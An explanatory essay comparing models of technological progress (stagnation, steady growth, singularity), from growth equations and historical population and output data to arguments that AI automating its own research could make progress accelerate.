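# Ideal-type paths of technological progress and what they imply for AI forecasts

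## The main paths and how bottlenecks and innovations decide between them

Any long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) contains an assumption about how technology progresses. Some forecasters expect progress to speed up until it outruns human understanding. Others expect it to continue at about the pace of the last century, slow down, or come in waves. The disagreement is much older than today's AI systems. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes a 1958 tribute in which Stanislaw Ulam recalled the mathematician John von Neumann speaking of "some essential singularity" that ever faster technology seemed to be approaching. Separately, to explain why incomes in rich countries keep rising, economists have since the 1960s built models in which growth comes from new ideas. Both groups now apply their models to AI, often using the same words to mean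 different things.

One way to compare these expectations is to treat each as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for sorting real cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Max Weber held that such a model exists nowhere in reality, and that researchers should judge it by its adequacy, not by its resemblance to the facts.

### Three worlds

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) propose three ideal types for the future of technology. They describe technological development as a continuing process of overcoming bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a task, input or unsolved problem whose slow progress holds back everything that depends on it. For example, a new chip design is of little use until some factory can make the chip. An innovation is a new idea put into use that raises the level of technology. In their account, the path technology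 takes depends on whether bottlenecks or innovations grow faster.

If bottlenecks outgrow innovations (B > I), the result is stagnation. As the world grows more complex, obstacles multiply and become harder to clear, each innovation takes more time and effort than the last, and the shortfall compounds. If the two grow together (B = I), the result is a steady state, in which bottlenecks may still become more numerous and difficult, but innovations keep pace. If innovations outgrow bottlenecks (B < I), the result is a singularity, in which each innovation makes the next one easier to create and spread. Fisher and Severini place both the futurist Ray Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns and the intelligence explosion on this path. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability that comes from AI helping to build better AI.

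Some paths fit less neatly, since development might swing between fast and slow periods or stay roughly linear for a long time. Fisher and Severini appear to count both under the steady state, because neither bottlenecks nor innovation prevails permanently. They add that the three worlds "need not be permanent states of affairs", so a society could move from one to another. They think that what matters for the AI debate is the path a person expects over at least the near future.

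Four assumptions lie underneath:

- Bottlenecks and innovations both arise at a rate proportional to the technological development already in place, other things being equal.
- A new bottleneck neither adds to that development nor subtracts from it.
- A new innovation does add to it, presumably in proportion to what is already there.
- Both become more demanding. People need more advanced technology to recognise the next bottleneck, and more advanced technology again to create the innovation that breaks it.

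Describing the shapes of the three worlds mathematically helps us check whether the worlds are distinct and whether they cover all the possibilities.

### The growth law

A single equation covers most of them:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, measured by whatever quantity the forecaster chooses to track, such as output per worker, transistors per chip, or how efficiently an AI system uses its computing power. The left-hand side is the gain in A per year, and the constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent, p, expresses how much existing technology helps or hinders the next gain. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) covers the whole range of exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, using r for p.

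Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in finite time, which Ord calls singular growth.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.03, so each version of the equation begins with growth of 3% a year. The table shows the results for five exponents and for an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling of 10.

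| Path | A after 10 years | A after 100 years | Growth rate in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = −1 | 1.26 | 2.6 | 0.4% |
| p = 0 (linear) | 1.30 | 4 | 0.75% |
| p = 0.5 (quadratic) | 1.32 | 6.25 | 1.2% |
| S-curve, ceiling 10 | 1.30 | 6.9 | 0.9% |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 1.35 | about 20 | 3% |
| p = 2 (singular) | 1.43 | infinite after 33 years | – |

For any exponent other than 1, A^(1−p) equals 1 + (1−p)kt after t years. With p = 0.5, the square root of A is therefore 2.5 after a century, and A is 6.25. With p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.03t), which grows without limit as t approaches 33⅓ years. A reaches 10 after 30 years, 100 after 33, and 1,000 less than four months later.

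The S-curve adds a term to the exponential equation, giving dA/dt = kA(1 − A/10). While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, starting at 2.7% instead of 3%. As A nears the ceiling of 10, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Yearly gains increase until A reaches 5, in year 73, and then shrink. Sandberg suggests this shape for knowledge if the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, because each discovery would then leave fewer to make.

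The paths in the table are hard to tell apart early on. After a decade the six levels range only from 1.26 to 1.43, and the straight line and the S-curve agree to the second decimal place, so a forecaster with ten years of slightly noisy data could defend almost any of them. Over longer periods, small differences in p matter much more. After a century, an exponent of 0.9 would take A to about 14 and an exponent of 1.1 would take it to about 35, compared with 20 for the exponential. The path with p = 1.1 does reach infinity, but only after 333 years, so a "singular" path does not necessarily reach infinity soon, or even grow fast on the scale of a human life.

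Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* derives the general formula for that date, which in the notation used here is 1/((p−1)k) for a path that starts at 1. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of explosion that tend to be lumped together as a "singularity". In Type I, growth rates increase without bound but stay finite at every moment. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. The growth law above cannot produce a Type I explosion, because every exponent over 1 leads to infinity at some date. Ord gives an equation that can, dA/dt = A log(A), whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. With a factor k = 0.03 in front and A starting at about 2.7, growth again begins at 3% a year. After a century it has risen to 60% a year and A has grown almost 200-million-fold, but A never becomes infinite. Ord calls this kind of growth super-exponential,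 a class that also includes singular growth.

Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models believes the infinity will really occur. The usual view is that some limit the models leave out takes over before the date when the equation reaches infinity, much as crowding ends exponential growth in an animal population. An equation with a singularity can still be the best description of a stretch of history, and Ord defends such models by arguing that they only need to beat equally simple alternatives over that stretch.

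Sandberg makes the same point against an argument for exponential growth from the economic literature. According to that argument, an exponent p above 1 implies infinite knowledge at some future date, and an exponent below 1 implies zero knowledge at some finite past date, so only p = 1 avoids both absurdities. (In the worked example, a linear path was at zero 33 years before the start.) Sandberg replies that a highly abstract model need not hold for all time in both directions, which seems right. His reply removes an easy reason for preferring the exponential path and for ruling out the singular one.

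### The idea production function

The growth law leaves open why p should have one value and not another. Economists approach this through the idea production function, an equation linking the rate of new ideas to the number of researchers and the ideas already found. In the version Ord uses, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year. If λ is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as many, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. Each time A doubles, the percentage improvement that a team of the same size can make in a year falls by a factor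 of 2^β, so it stays the same if β is 0 and halves if β is 1.

β can vary widely. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) estimates it at near 3 for the United States economy as a whole, assuming λ = 1, and near 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips. If technology doubled, a fixed team would make an eighth of its former percentage progress in the economy as a whole, but 87% of it in chips.

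If the number of researchers never changes, the function reduces to the growth law with p = 1 − β, so any positive β puts p below 1 and percentage growth fades. In practice the number of researchers has grown, and the outcome depends on how fast. Let L grow at n per cent a year, and call the percentage growth rate of technology g. The equation then implies that g itself changes at the rate λn − βg, where λn is the increase due to additional researchers and βg is the decrease due to ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. Both terms are in per cent per year, so they can be subtracted, and this is probably as close as the standard formula comes to Fisher and Severini's comparison of innovations with bottlenecks.

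In Jones's model, an imbalance corrects itself, provided the growth of the research workforce comes from outside the model, whereas Fisher and Severini describe imbalances that compound, negatively under stagnation and positively on the way to a singularity. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a research workforce growing at n = 3% a year, for example, technology that is improving by 2% a year faces a drag of 3 × 2% = 6% against a push of 3%, so growth slows. If technology is improving by only 0.5% a year, the drag is 1.5% and growth picks up. In both cases growth settles at λn/β, which here is 1% a year.

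For an imbalance to feed on itself, research effort has to depend on the level of technology. AI makes that possible in principle, because better software can mean more researchers. Ord considers the extreme case in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. A is then the efficiency of the software, and doubling A effectively doubles L. Substituting this into the idea production function gives the growth law with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular whenever λ exceeds β. With λ = 1, Jones's estimate for chips gives p = 1.8 and his estimate for the whole economy gives p = −1. Complete automation of research therefore produces runaway growth in the first case and progress that keeps slowing in the second. Neither estimate was for AI software, so neither settles what would happen there.

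Jones works through a partial version, in which machines take over a share α of research tasks and people do the rest. If duplication is ignored, the long-run growth rate of technology is then n/(β − α). Suppose β is two-thirds and the population grows at 1% a year. Technology grows at 1.5% a year with no automation, at 3% once machines do a third of the tasks, and at 15% once they do 60%. When α reaches β, the model becomes singular and there is no longer a constant growth rate. Jones is wary of this result because computers, lasers, the internet and other research tools have automated parts of discovery for a century or more, yet American growth rates have not risen. He allows that growth might have fallen without these tools, but he takes the record as a sign that the account is incomplete.

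### Where the scheme is loose

Fisher and Severini compare B with I but never give units for either. Each could be a count of unsolved problems, the difficulty of the hardest problem, or the yearly change in that difficulty, and their assumptions do not settle which. If innovations arrive at a rate proportional to A, and each one adds an amount proportional to A, then yearly progress is proportional to A². This is the p = 2 path, which becomes infinite after 33 years in the example. On a looser reading, the two assumptions are the same assumption stated twice, and p is 1. Either way, the assumption that innovations become more demanding must lower the exponent, but Fisher and Severini do not specify by how much, and nearly the whole outcome depends on that amount.

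The word "bottleneck" also covers two mechanisms that economists keep apart. Fisher and Severini take it from work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on uneven innovation, in which a lagging sector slows every other sector that needs its products. They combine this with work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that a given research effort yields less and less. This second mechanism, β, acts smoothly, and more researchers can offset it. The first depends on how easily one input can replace another. If experiments need both clever researchers and large computers, and neither can replace the other, adding researchers alone eventually achieves very little. Aghion and colleagues use "bottlenecks" mainly in this sense when they list objections to a singularity, and their first example is an essential task that nobody has managed to automate. They add that the search for new ideas can itself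 be a bottleneck, even under complete automation. A forecaster who expects "bottlenecks" to slow AI could mean any of these, and different evidence bears on each.

A more serious difficulty is that Fisher and Severini's question distinguishes exponential growth from steady-state growth and stagnation, and they call the exponential case the singularity. To an economist, exponential growth and steady-state growth are the same thing. Jones defines a balanced growth path as one on which every variable grows at a constant exponential rate. Income per person in the United States has stayed close to such a path for some 150 years, growing at around 2% a year. It has risen roughly twentyfold, about the same as in the p = 1 row of the table, without ever heading for infinity. American history therefore belongs in the singularity world under the wording of Fisher and Severini's question, but in the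 steady state under their condition that B equals I.

Others share this confusion. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in circulation, including exponential or faster change, infinite progress in finite time (which he thinks few people if any find plausible), and the inflexion point of an S-curve, where acceleration gives way to slowing down. In that last sense, a singularity is the point at which rapid progress starts coming to an end.

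"Steady state" is too narrow in one use and too broad in another. Economists use it for growth at any constant percentage rate, so 2% a year and 20% a year are both steady states. This matters because a jump from one constant rate to a higher one is among the main possibilities for AI. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* lists it alongside a fall in the growth rate and the two types of explosion, and gives the Industrial Revolution as the precedent, when world growth went from near zero to something over 2% a year. None of the three worlds covers such a jump, which would feel like a singularity while it was happening but look like a steady state two generations later. Fisher and Severini's use of the term is broader and includes long cycles and straight lines, neither of which has a constant percentage rate.

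On the linear path in the table, growth falls from 3% a year to 0.75%, which an economist would call a marked slowdown. But exponential growth also appears as a straight line when drawn on a ratio scale, where equal steps up the page are equal percentage increases. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, use "linear" in this second sense when they describe American income per person as lying close to a linear trend.

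The choice of scale is harder for AI because intelligence has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, under which the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A dispute over whether AI progress is linear or exponential may therefore have no content until the parties agree on what A measures. Ord shows that the boundary between singular and non-singular growth still holds after a change from one scale to the other, unlike the boundaries between linear, exponential and super-exponential growth, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

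Stagnation, finally, can mean either that progress slows down but continues forever or that it stops. Ideas getting harder to find can produce only the slowdown, because as long as k is positive, every path in the growth law eventually passes any given level, even with p = −1. Jones's projection for the United States is a slowdown of this kind. He calculates that if rising education, a growing share of workers in research and similar one-off gains all run out, leaving population growth of 1% a year as the only source of growth, living standards would grow at 0.3% a year instead of 2%. They would then take about 230 years to double instead of 35.

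A true plateau needs some further cause. Useful ideas may run out, as on the S-curve, or researchers may. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate, technology approaches a fixed maximum, even if ideas never become harder to find. With β = 3, λ = 1, initial technology growth of 2% a year and a research workforce shrinking by 1% a year, his formula gives a maximum of 1.9 times the starting level. With β = 0, the maximum is 7.4 times the starting level. The distinction matters for AI because a slowdown delays a given capability, while a plateau may rule it out.

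### What the scheme is still good for

The three worlds are still useful. Fisher and Severini offer them as reference points for sorting expectations, and by Weber's standard their vagueness about units is a fault only if it leads people to sort cases wrongly. It does for exponential growth, where the economists' terms are better. But the main division holds up well, since economists who start from equations arrive at nearly the same three categories. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask by what percentage the yearly flow of improvements in AI software rises when the level of that software rises by 1%, with outside inputs such as human labour held constant. If the answer is below 1, growth fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, a case they call a "knife-edge". If it is above 1, AI progress accelerates without outside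 help. In the simple growth law, that percentage is p.

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the percentage can change, which gives a definite meaning to the remark that no world need be permanent. It can fall when an input such as human judgement, computing power for experiments or good data becomes scarce, and they model a bottleneck as such a fall. A period of self-sustaining acceleration could then end even if the original estimate was correct. This describes bottlenecks better than a fixed β does, and it is closer than the textbook formula to Fisher and Severini's verbal description. It also makes forecasting harder. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited range of A can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes that the equation keeps its form outside that range.

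Fernald and Jones had made a similar observation about the economy as a whole. They sketch the productivity of research as a single curve that declines up to the present and then splits into several possible futures. Productivity may keep declining, rise as ideas become easier to find, rise and then drop to zero when no ideas are left, or move in waves as one general-purpose technology follows another. Economists usually assume a single power of A throughout because steady growth requires it mathematically, but Fernald and Jones concede that this convenient assumption might not be realistic. They also argue that a century and a half of nearly constant growth does not show that the United States is on a steady-state path, because by their accounting most of the growth since 1950 came from increases in schooling and research effort that cannot continue indefinitely.

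## The case from history for ever faster progress

The world economy now doubles in about two decades, whereas its earliest doublings probably took millennia. People who expect growth to speed up argue that this long record is a better guide than the last century and a half, and that anyone who expects today's rates to last is predicting a break with it. The argument is more than a century old, and its supporters have measured progress by coal, computing power, world population and economic output.

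### Coal and the law of squares

The American historian Henry Adams made an early attempt to measure the acceleration. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he used coal as his measure and estimated that the power the world got from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the rise came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840. As a rough check, he halved the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean steamer once for each decade back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

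A doubling every ten years, or about 7% a year, is fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration in Adams's law comes from comparing doubling times across centuries. He proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, tentatively carried a similar rate back to 1400, and supposed that earlier progress was almost too slow to measure. He had no data for any of this and admitted that, until the experts agreed, "theory may assume what it likes". He still concluded that Americans alive in 2000 would command "unlimited power".

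Adams tried to date the end of the process in a 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases and assumed that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way around 1600 to a mechanical phase of 300 years. An electric phase would last about seventeen and a half years from 1900, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing human thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. The last stretch of his curve of progress is nearly vertical. He did not claim to know what would follow the limit, but suggested either an indefinitely long standstill or human control of cosmic forces.

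Adams's dates are worth very little, even though the later one may look impressive now, because the rule behind them depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, so the electric phase lasts about 17 years if the previous phase is counted in years, but if that phase is counted as 3 centuries, the electric phase lasts about 1.7 centuries, until the 2070s. His comparison between the nineteenth century and earlier ones was sounder, and later writers returned to it with better data.

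### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

As Ulam recalled it, von Neumann said that beyond the singularity human affairs "as we know them, could not continue", but he gave no dates or measurements. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a mechanism in 1993, in the essay that Sandberg credits with coining the term "technological singularity". Vinge expected progress to speed up sharply once something more intelligent than a human was driving it. He saw three ways to reach such intelligence: AI, the amplification of human intelligence, and intelligence distributed across a network.

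Vinge argues by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

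Sandberg suggests modelling this as growth in which each new technology shortens the next doubling time. Whether such growth ever reaches infinity depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. But if the second takes half of ten years, the third a third of ten years, the fourth a quarter, and so on, only four doublings fit into the first 21 years. In that case, growth speeds up without limit but never becomes infinite.

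The inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns leads to a path of this second kind. Kurzweil observes that any single technology follows an S-curve. A method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip improves exponentially until it has exhausted its potential. Before it levels off completely, a different method that is already improving takes over, and engineers develop this successor with tools that the earlier method made possible. Total progress therefore continues even though every technology eventually stalls.

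So far, this gives only steady exponential growth. If every technology in the chain multiplied performance by ten and lasted 20 years, performance would grow by about 12% a year indefinitely. For growth to accelerate, successive S-curves have to take less time or raise performance by a larger factor. Kurzweil argued that they do take less time, because the rate of fundamental changes in method doubles every decade. (He based this on a list of milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, who saw one large S-curve in it.) He also argued that successful technologies attract more and more money.

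Kurzweil's equations make the speed of technology proportional to the world's knowledge, and the growth of knowledge proportional to that speed. These assumptions give exponential growth. He then multiplies the growth of knowledge by the resources available for computation, which he assumes are also growing exponentially. The growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially, so knowledge grows double-exponentially. Sandberg asks why these resources should follow a fixed exponential path, since a society with more knowledge would presumably have more to spend. If knowledge did increase the resources, knowledge in the model would become infinite at a finite date.

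Kurzweil resisted that conclusion in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, some of whose own models did reach infinity. He found it hard to justify an exponent p above 1 for the growth of knowledge, and preferred

dA/dt = kA log A

where A is the stock of knowledge. He reasoned by analogy with networks. Doubling the number of internet users doubles the number of people who benefit, which accounts for the factor A. The benefit to each user, he thought, rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, which accounts for log A. On this reckoning, a network that grows from one million to two million users becomes about 2.1 times as valuable. Under Metcalfe's law, which makes value proportional to the square of the number of users, it would become four times as valuable. Kurzweil also considered infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster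 than a double exponential.

Ord uses this equation to show that growth can be super-exponential without being singular. But it lies right at the boundary. Squaring the logarithm, or raising it to any other power above 1, makes growth reach infinity at a finite date, as Sandberg shows in going through Moravec's models. It is hard to imagine a historical record of technology good enough to distinguish between these cases. Kurzweil therefore relies on the network analogy and his prior judgement that infinity is absurd to avoid an infinite result.

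### More people, more ideas

The population record is much longer than the computing record, and for most of its length it gives better support to singular growth. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population estimates. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains the reasoning behind the curve. Two towns that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% a year combined, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. But real people compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying has the larger effect, a larger population should grow at a higher percentage rate.

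If the growth rate is proportional to the population, p is 2 in the growth law, where A is the number of people. The solution is a hyperbola, in which population equals a constant divided by the time left until the date when it becomes infinite. Von Foerster's team put that date at Friday 13 November 2026. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, they were evidently joking about the day, but the fit was serious. The table uses a simplified version of their curve, 200 billion divided by the number of years remaining, chosen to match the 3 billion people alive in 1960.

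| Date | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 |
| November 2025 | 200 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

A curve that fitted several centuries of population data was too high by a fifth within 40 years and by a factor of almost four within 60. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the day the curve had predicted an infinite population.

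The best-known model of what drove the curve, published by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, helps explain why the curve fitted for so long and then failed. Kremer assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because more people have more ideas, and that better technology raises output. He also assumed that extra output fed extra people instead of making anyone richer, so income per person stayed at subsistence level.

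Suppose that twice the technology can feed twice as many people, and that a population of 10 million is growing by 0.1% a year. When the population reaches 20 million, twice as many people are having ideas, so it is growing by 0.2% a year. The first doubling takes 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125, and the model's population becomes infinite after 1,000 years.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had indeed risen roughly in proportion to population. His estimates put the growth law's p between 2.0 and 2.2. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar pattern for the world economy, whose growth rate rose roughly in line with its size.

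Roodman fitted a more careful version to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His preferred series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The model includes random shocks whose effects carry forward, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the timing of everything after it. The fit gives a p of about 1.55 and a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a 95% range of about 16 years either way. Extending the data back a million years moves the median date to 2060 if the model uses yearly figures since 1950, or to 2041 if it uses one figure per decade.

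Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but in the fitted model it is practically certain. He does not believe output will really become infinite, since the model ignores limits such as energy. He shows that adding a natural resource that growth depletes can turn the explosion into a collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow enormously or shrink.

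Roodman also gives a theoretical reason to take acceleration seriously. He imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. If it reinvests enough over a generation to double all four, yearly output quadruples, because twice the inputs are used twice as productively. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy can add four units of each input in the next generation instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. All four have then tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard economic models avoid this outcome by assuming that technology and labour grow at constant rates set outside the model. Roodman therefore thinks that steady growth, rather than acceleration, needs explaining.

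### Where the loop broke

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's assumption that extra output becomes extra people no longer held. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s, even though the world had become much richer. One common explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

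In Roodman's own equations, explosive growth depends heavily on population growing with output. His illustrative version assumes that higher output leads to more of every input, including people. The economy can then explode unless each doubling of technology cuts the yield of a given research budget by a factor of more than 512. He reworks American data since 1930 and gets a factor of about 8, so ideas are getting harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent an explosion. Holding population constant in the same equations lowers the threshold from 512 to about 3, so a factor of 8 is more than enough to prevent one.

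World output has departed less from its curve than population has, because incomes kept rising as birth rates fell. But growth since 1990 has still been slower and steadier than Roodman's model would predict from earlier history. When Roodman fits the model to population alone, the median date at which it reaches infinity moves from 2047 to 2175. Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the most plausible growth models can account for both the earlier acceleration and the steadier growth that followed. In those models, as in Jones's, steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. The same models produce super-exponential growth if higher output leads to more people.

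Supporters of the historical argument reply that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and research. A society that no longer turns wealth into children could still turn it into computers, and if those computers can do research, more output would again mean more researchers. Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* shows that the world economy's past doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy suggested that AI with human-level research ability would put growth back on that path. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

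This reply is coherent, but it gives up part of the original argument, because forecasters could no longer use the hyperbola to predict a date once the population trend ended. The historical record can at most support the conditional claim that growth accelerates when output can be used to produce more minds. Whether AI systems will count as minds in this sense depends on how well they can replace human researchers, which we can't learn from premodern population figures.

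### One curve or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the record supports even the conditional claim. He examined several sets of premodern growth estimates and judged most of them "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump from one growth rate to a higher one fits the evidence at least as well. He also suspects, from some reading on the history of agriculture, that Kremer's model exaggerates innovation's role in premodern growth.

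The ancient evidence for acceleration depends heavily on uncertain population estimates. Commonly used figures put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply that population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth clearly accelerated. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed. Estimates for the ancient world could be wrong by that much.

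Estimates of world output have the same problem. For dates before 1500, Roodman often has to assume that income per person rose and fell with population, so his series is largely derived from the population series. He tested its sensitivity by scaling the figures up or down, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and the date at which output is projected to become infinite moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts all the old figures in the same direction. It does not cover the case where the figure for one date is too high and the next too low, an error that could create or hide an acceleration.

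In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration. He also argued that the better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, and that a model with a few constant growth rates fits this pattern badly, even though it has more parameters to adjust and so should fit better. Christiano added that the idea of separate agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork about the past that Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures.

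Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rates rose in strict proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to an exponent of p = 2. Any exponent above 1, including Roodman's own 1.55, leads to infinity in finite time, so evidence against strict proportionality is not evidence against singular growth. This seems correct, though it does not make the ancient data any better.

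Roodman is open to the idea that growth accelerates in separate jumps rather than along a smooth curve. When he fits his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95% of the paths it generates. In similar tests for 1870 and 1913, actual output is also above the 90th percentile, which suggests that industrialisation was more than random variation around a smooth trend. He would put significant weight on all of the jumps being in the past. But he adds that jumps can also lead to a singularity if each is larger and comes sooner than the last, as might be true of the growth modes that Hanson (1998) describes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Any estimate of when a third jump would come is close to a guess, because there are only two familiar ones to work from, farming and industry.

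## The case that AI research will feed on itself

A second argument for ever faster progress is that if AI systems took over the research that improves AI, each improvement would strengthen the research effort behind the next one. Someone who distrusts every estimate of world population before 1500 could still accept this argument and expect explosive progress. However, the mechanism does not always produce acceleration, and economists and AI researchers have gradually worked out when it does.

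### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

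Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good's definition and first inference are hard to fault, but he does not establish how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the successor designs a machine 5% more capable than itself, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more capable than the first.

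Improvements might shrink like this because of diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a more capable machine is also harder to improve. Good's explosion is still possible, but only if the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

### Adding up the doublings

In an early essay on the singularity, Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of this feedback loop. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose that AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work of speeding up computers, and that each doubling still takes two years of work as the AI systems experience it. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one calendar year. The next doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would become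 infinite four years after the AI systems take over.

This result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work, which means β = 0 in the idea production function. The table keeps the first doubling at two years and lets the work per doubling grow, assuming that twice as much research effort always gets twice as much done (λ = 1).

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | β | Successive doublings (years) | Time until infinity |
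|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.4 times as much | 0.5 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 6.8 years |
| Twice as much | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |
| Four times as much | 2 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | never |

If AI does all the research, mild diminishing returns only delay the explosion. When each doubling takes exactly twice the work of the last, the AI's extra speed makes up for the extra work, and growth is exponential. When each doubling takes more than twice the work of the last, progress slows down, even though the AI never stops improving.

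The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already published a more detailed model, in which the loop runs through money and hardware. It has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that one year of spending at R = 1 and the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. In the first equation, the community grows by the machines this money buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant a at 0.173 so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years, his estimate of the trend at the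 time. A community of size 2 halves it every two years.

For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this takes about 4.6 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because the existing scientists keep making computers cheaper and even a small budget eventually buys a lot of machines.

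He thought 0.1 was a reasonable value. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, roughly enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years, or around 2036, provided that someone had by then worked out how to make the machines think.

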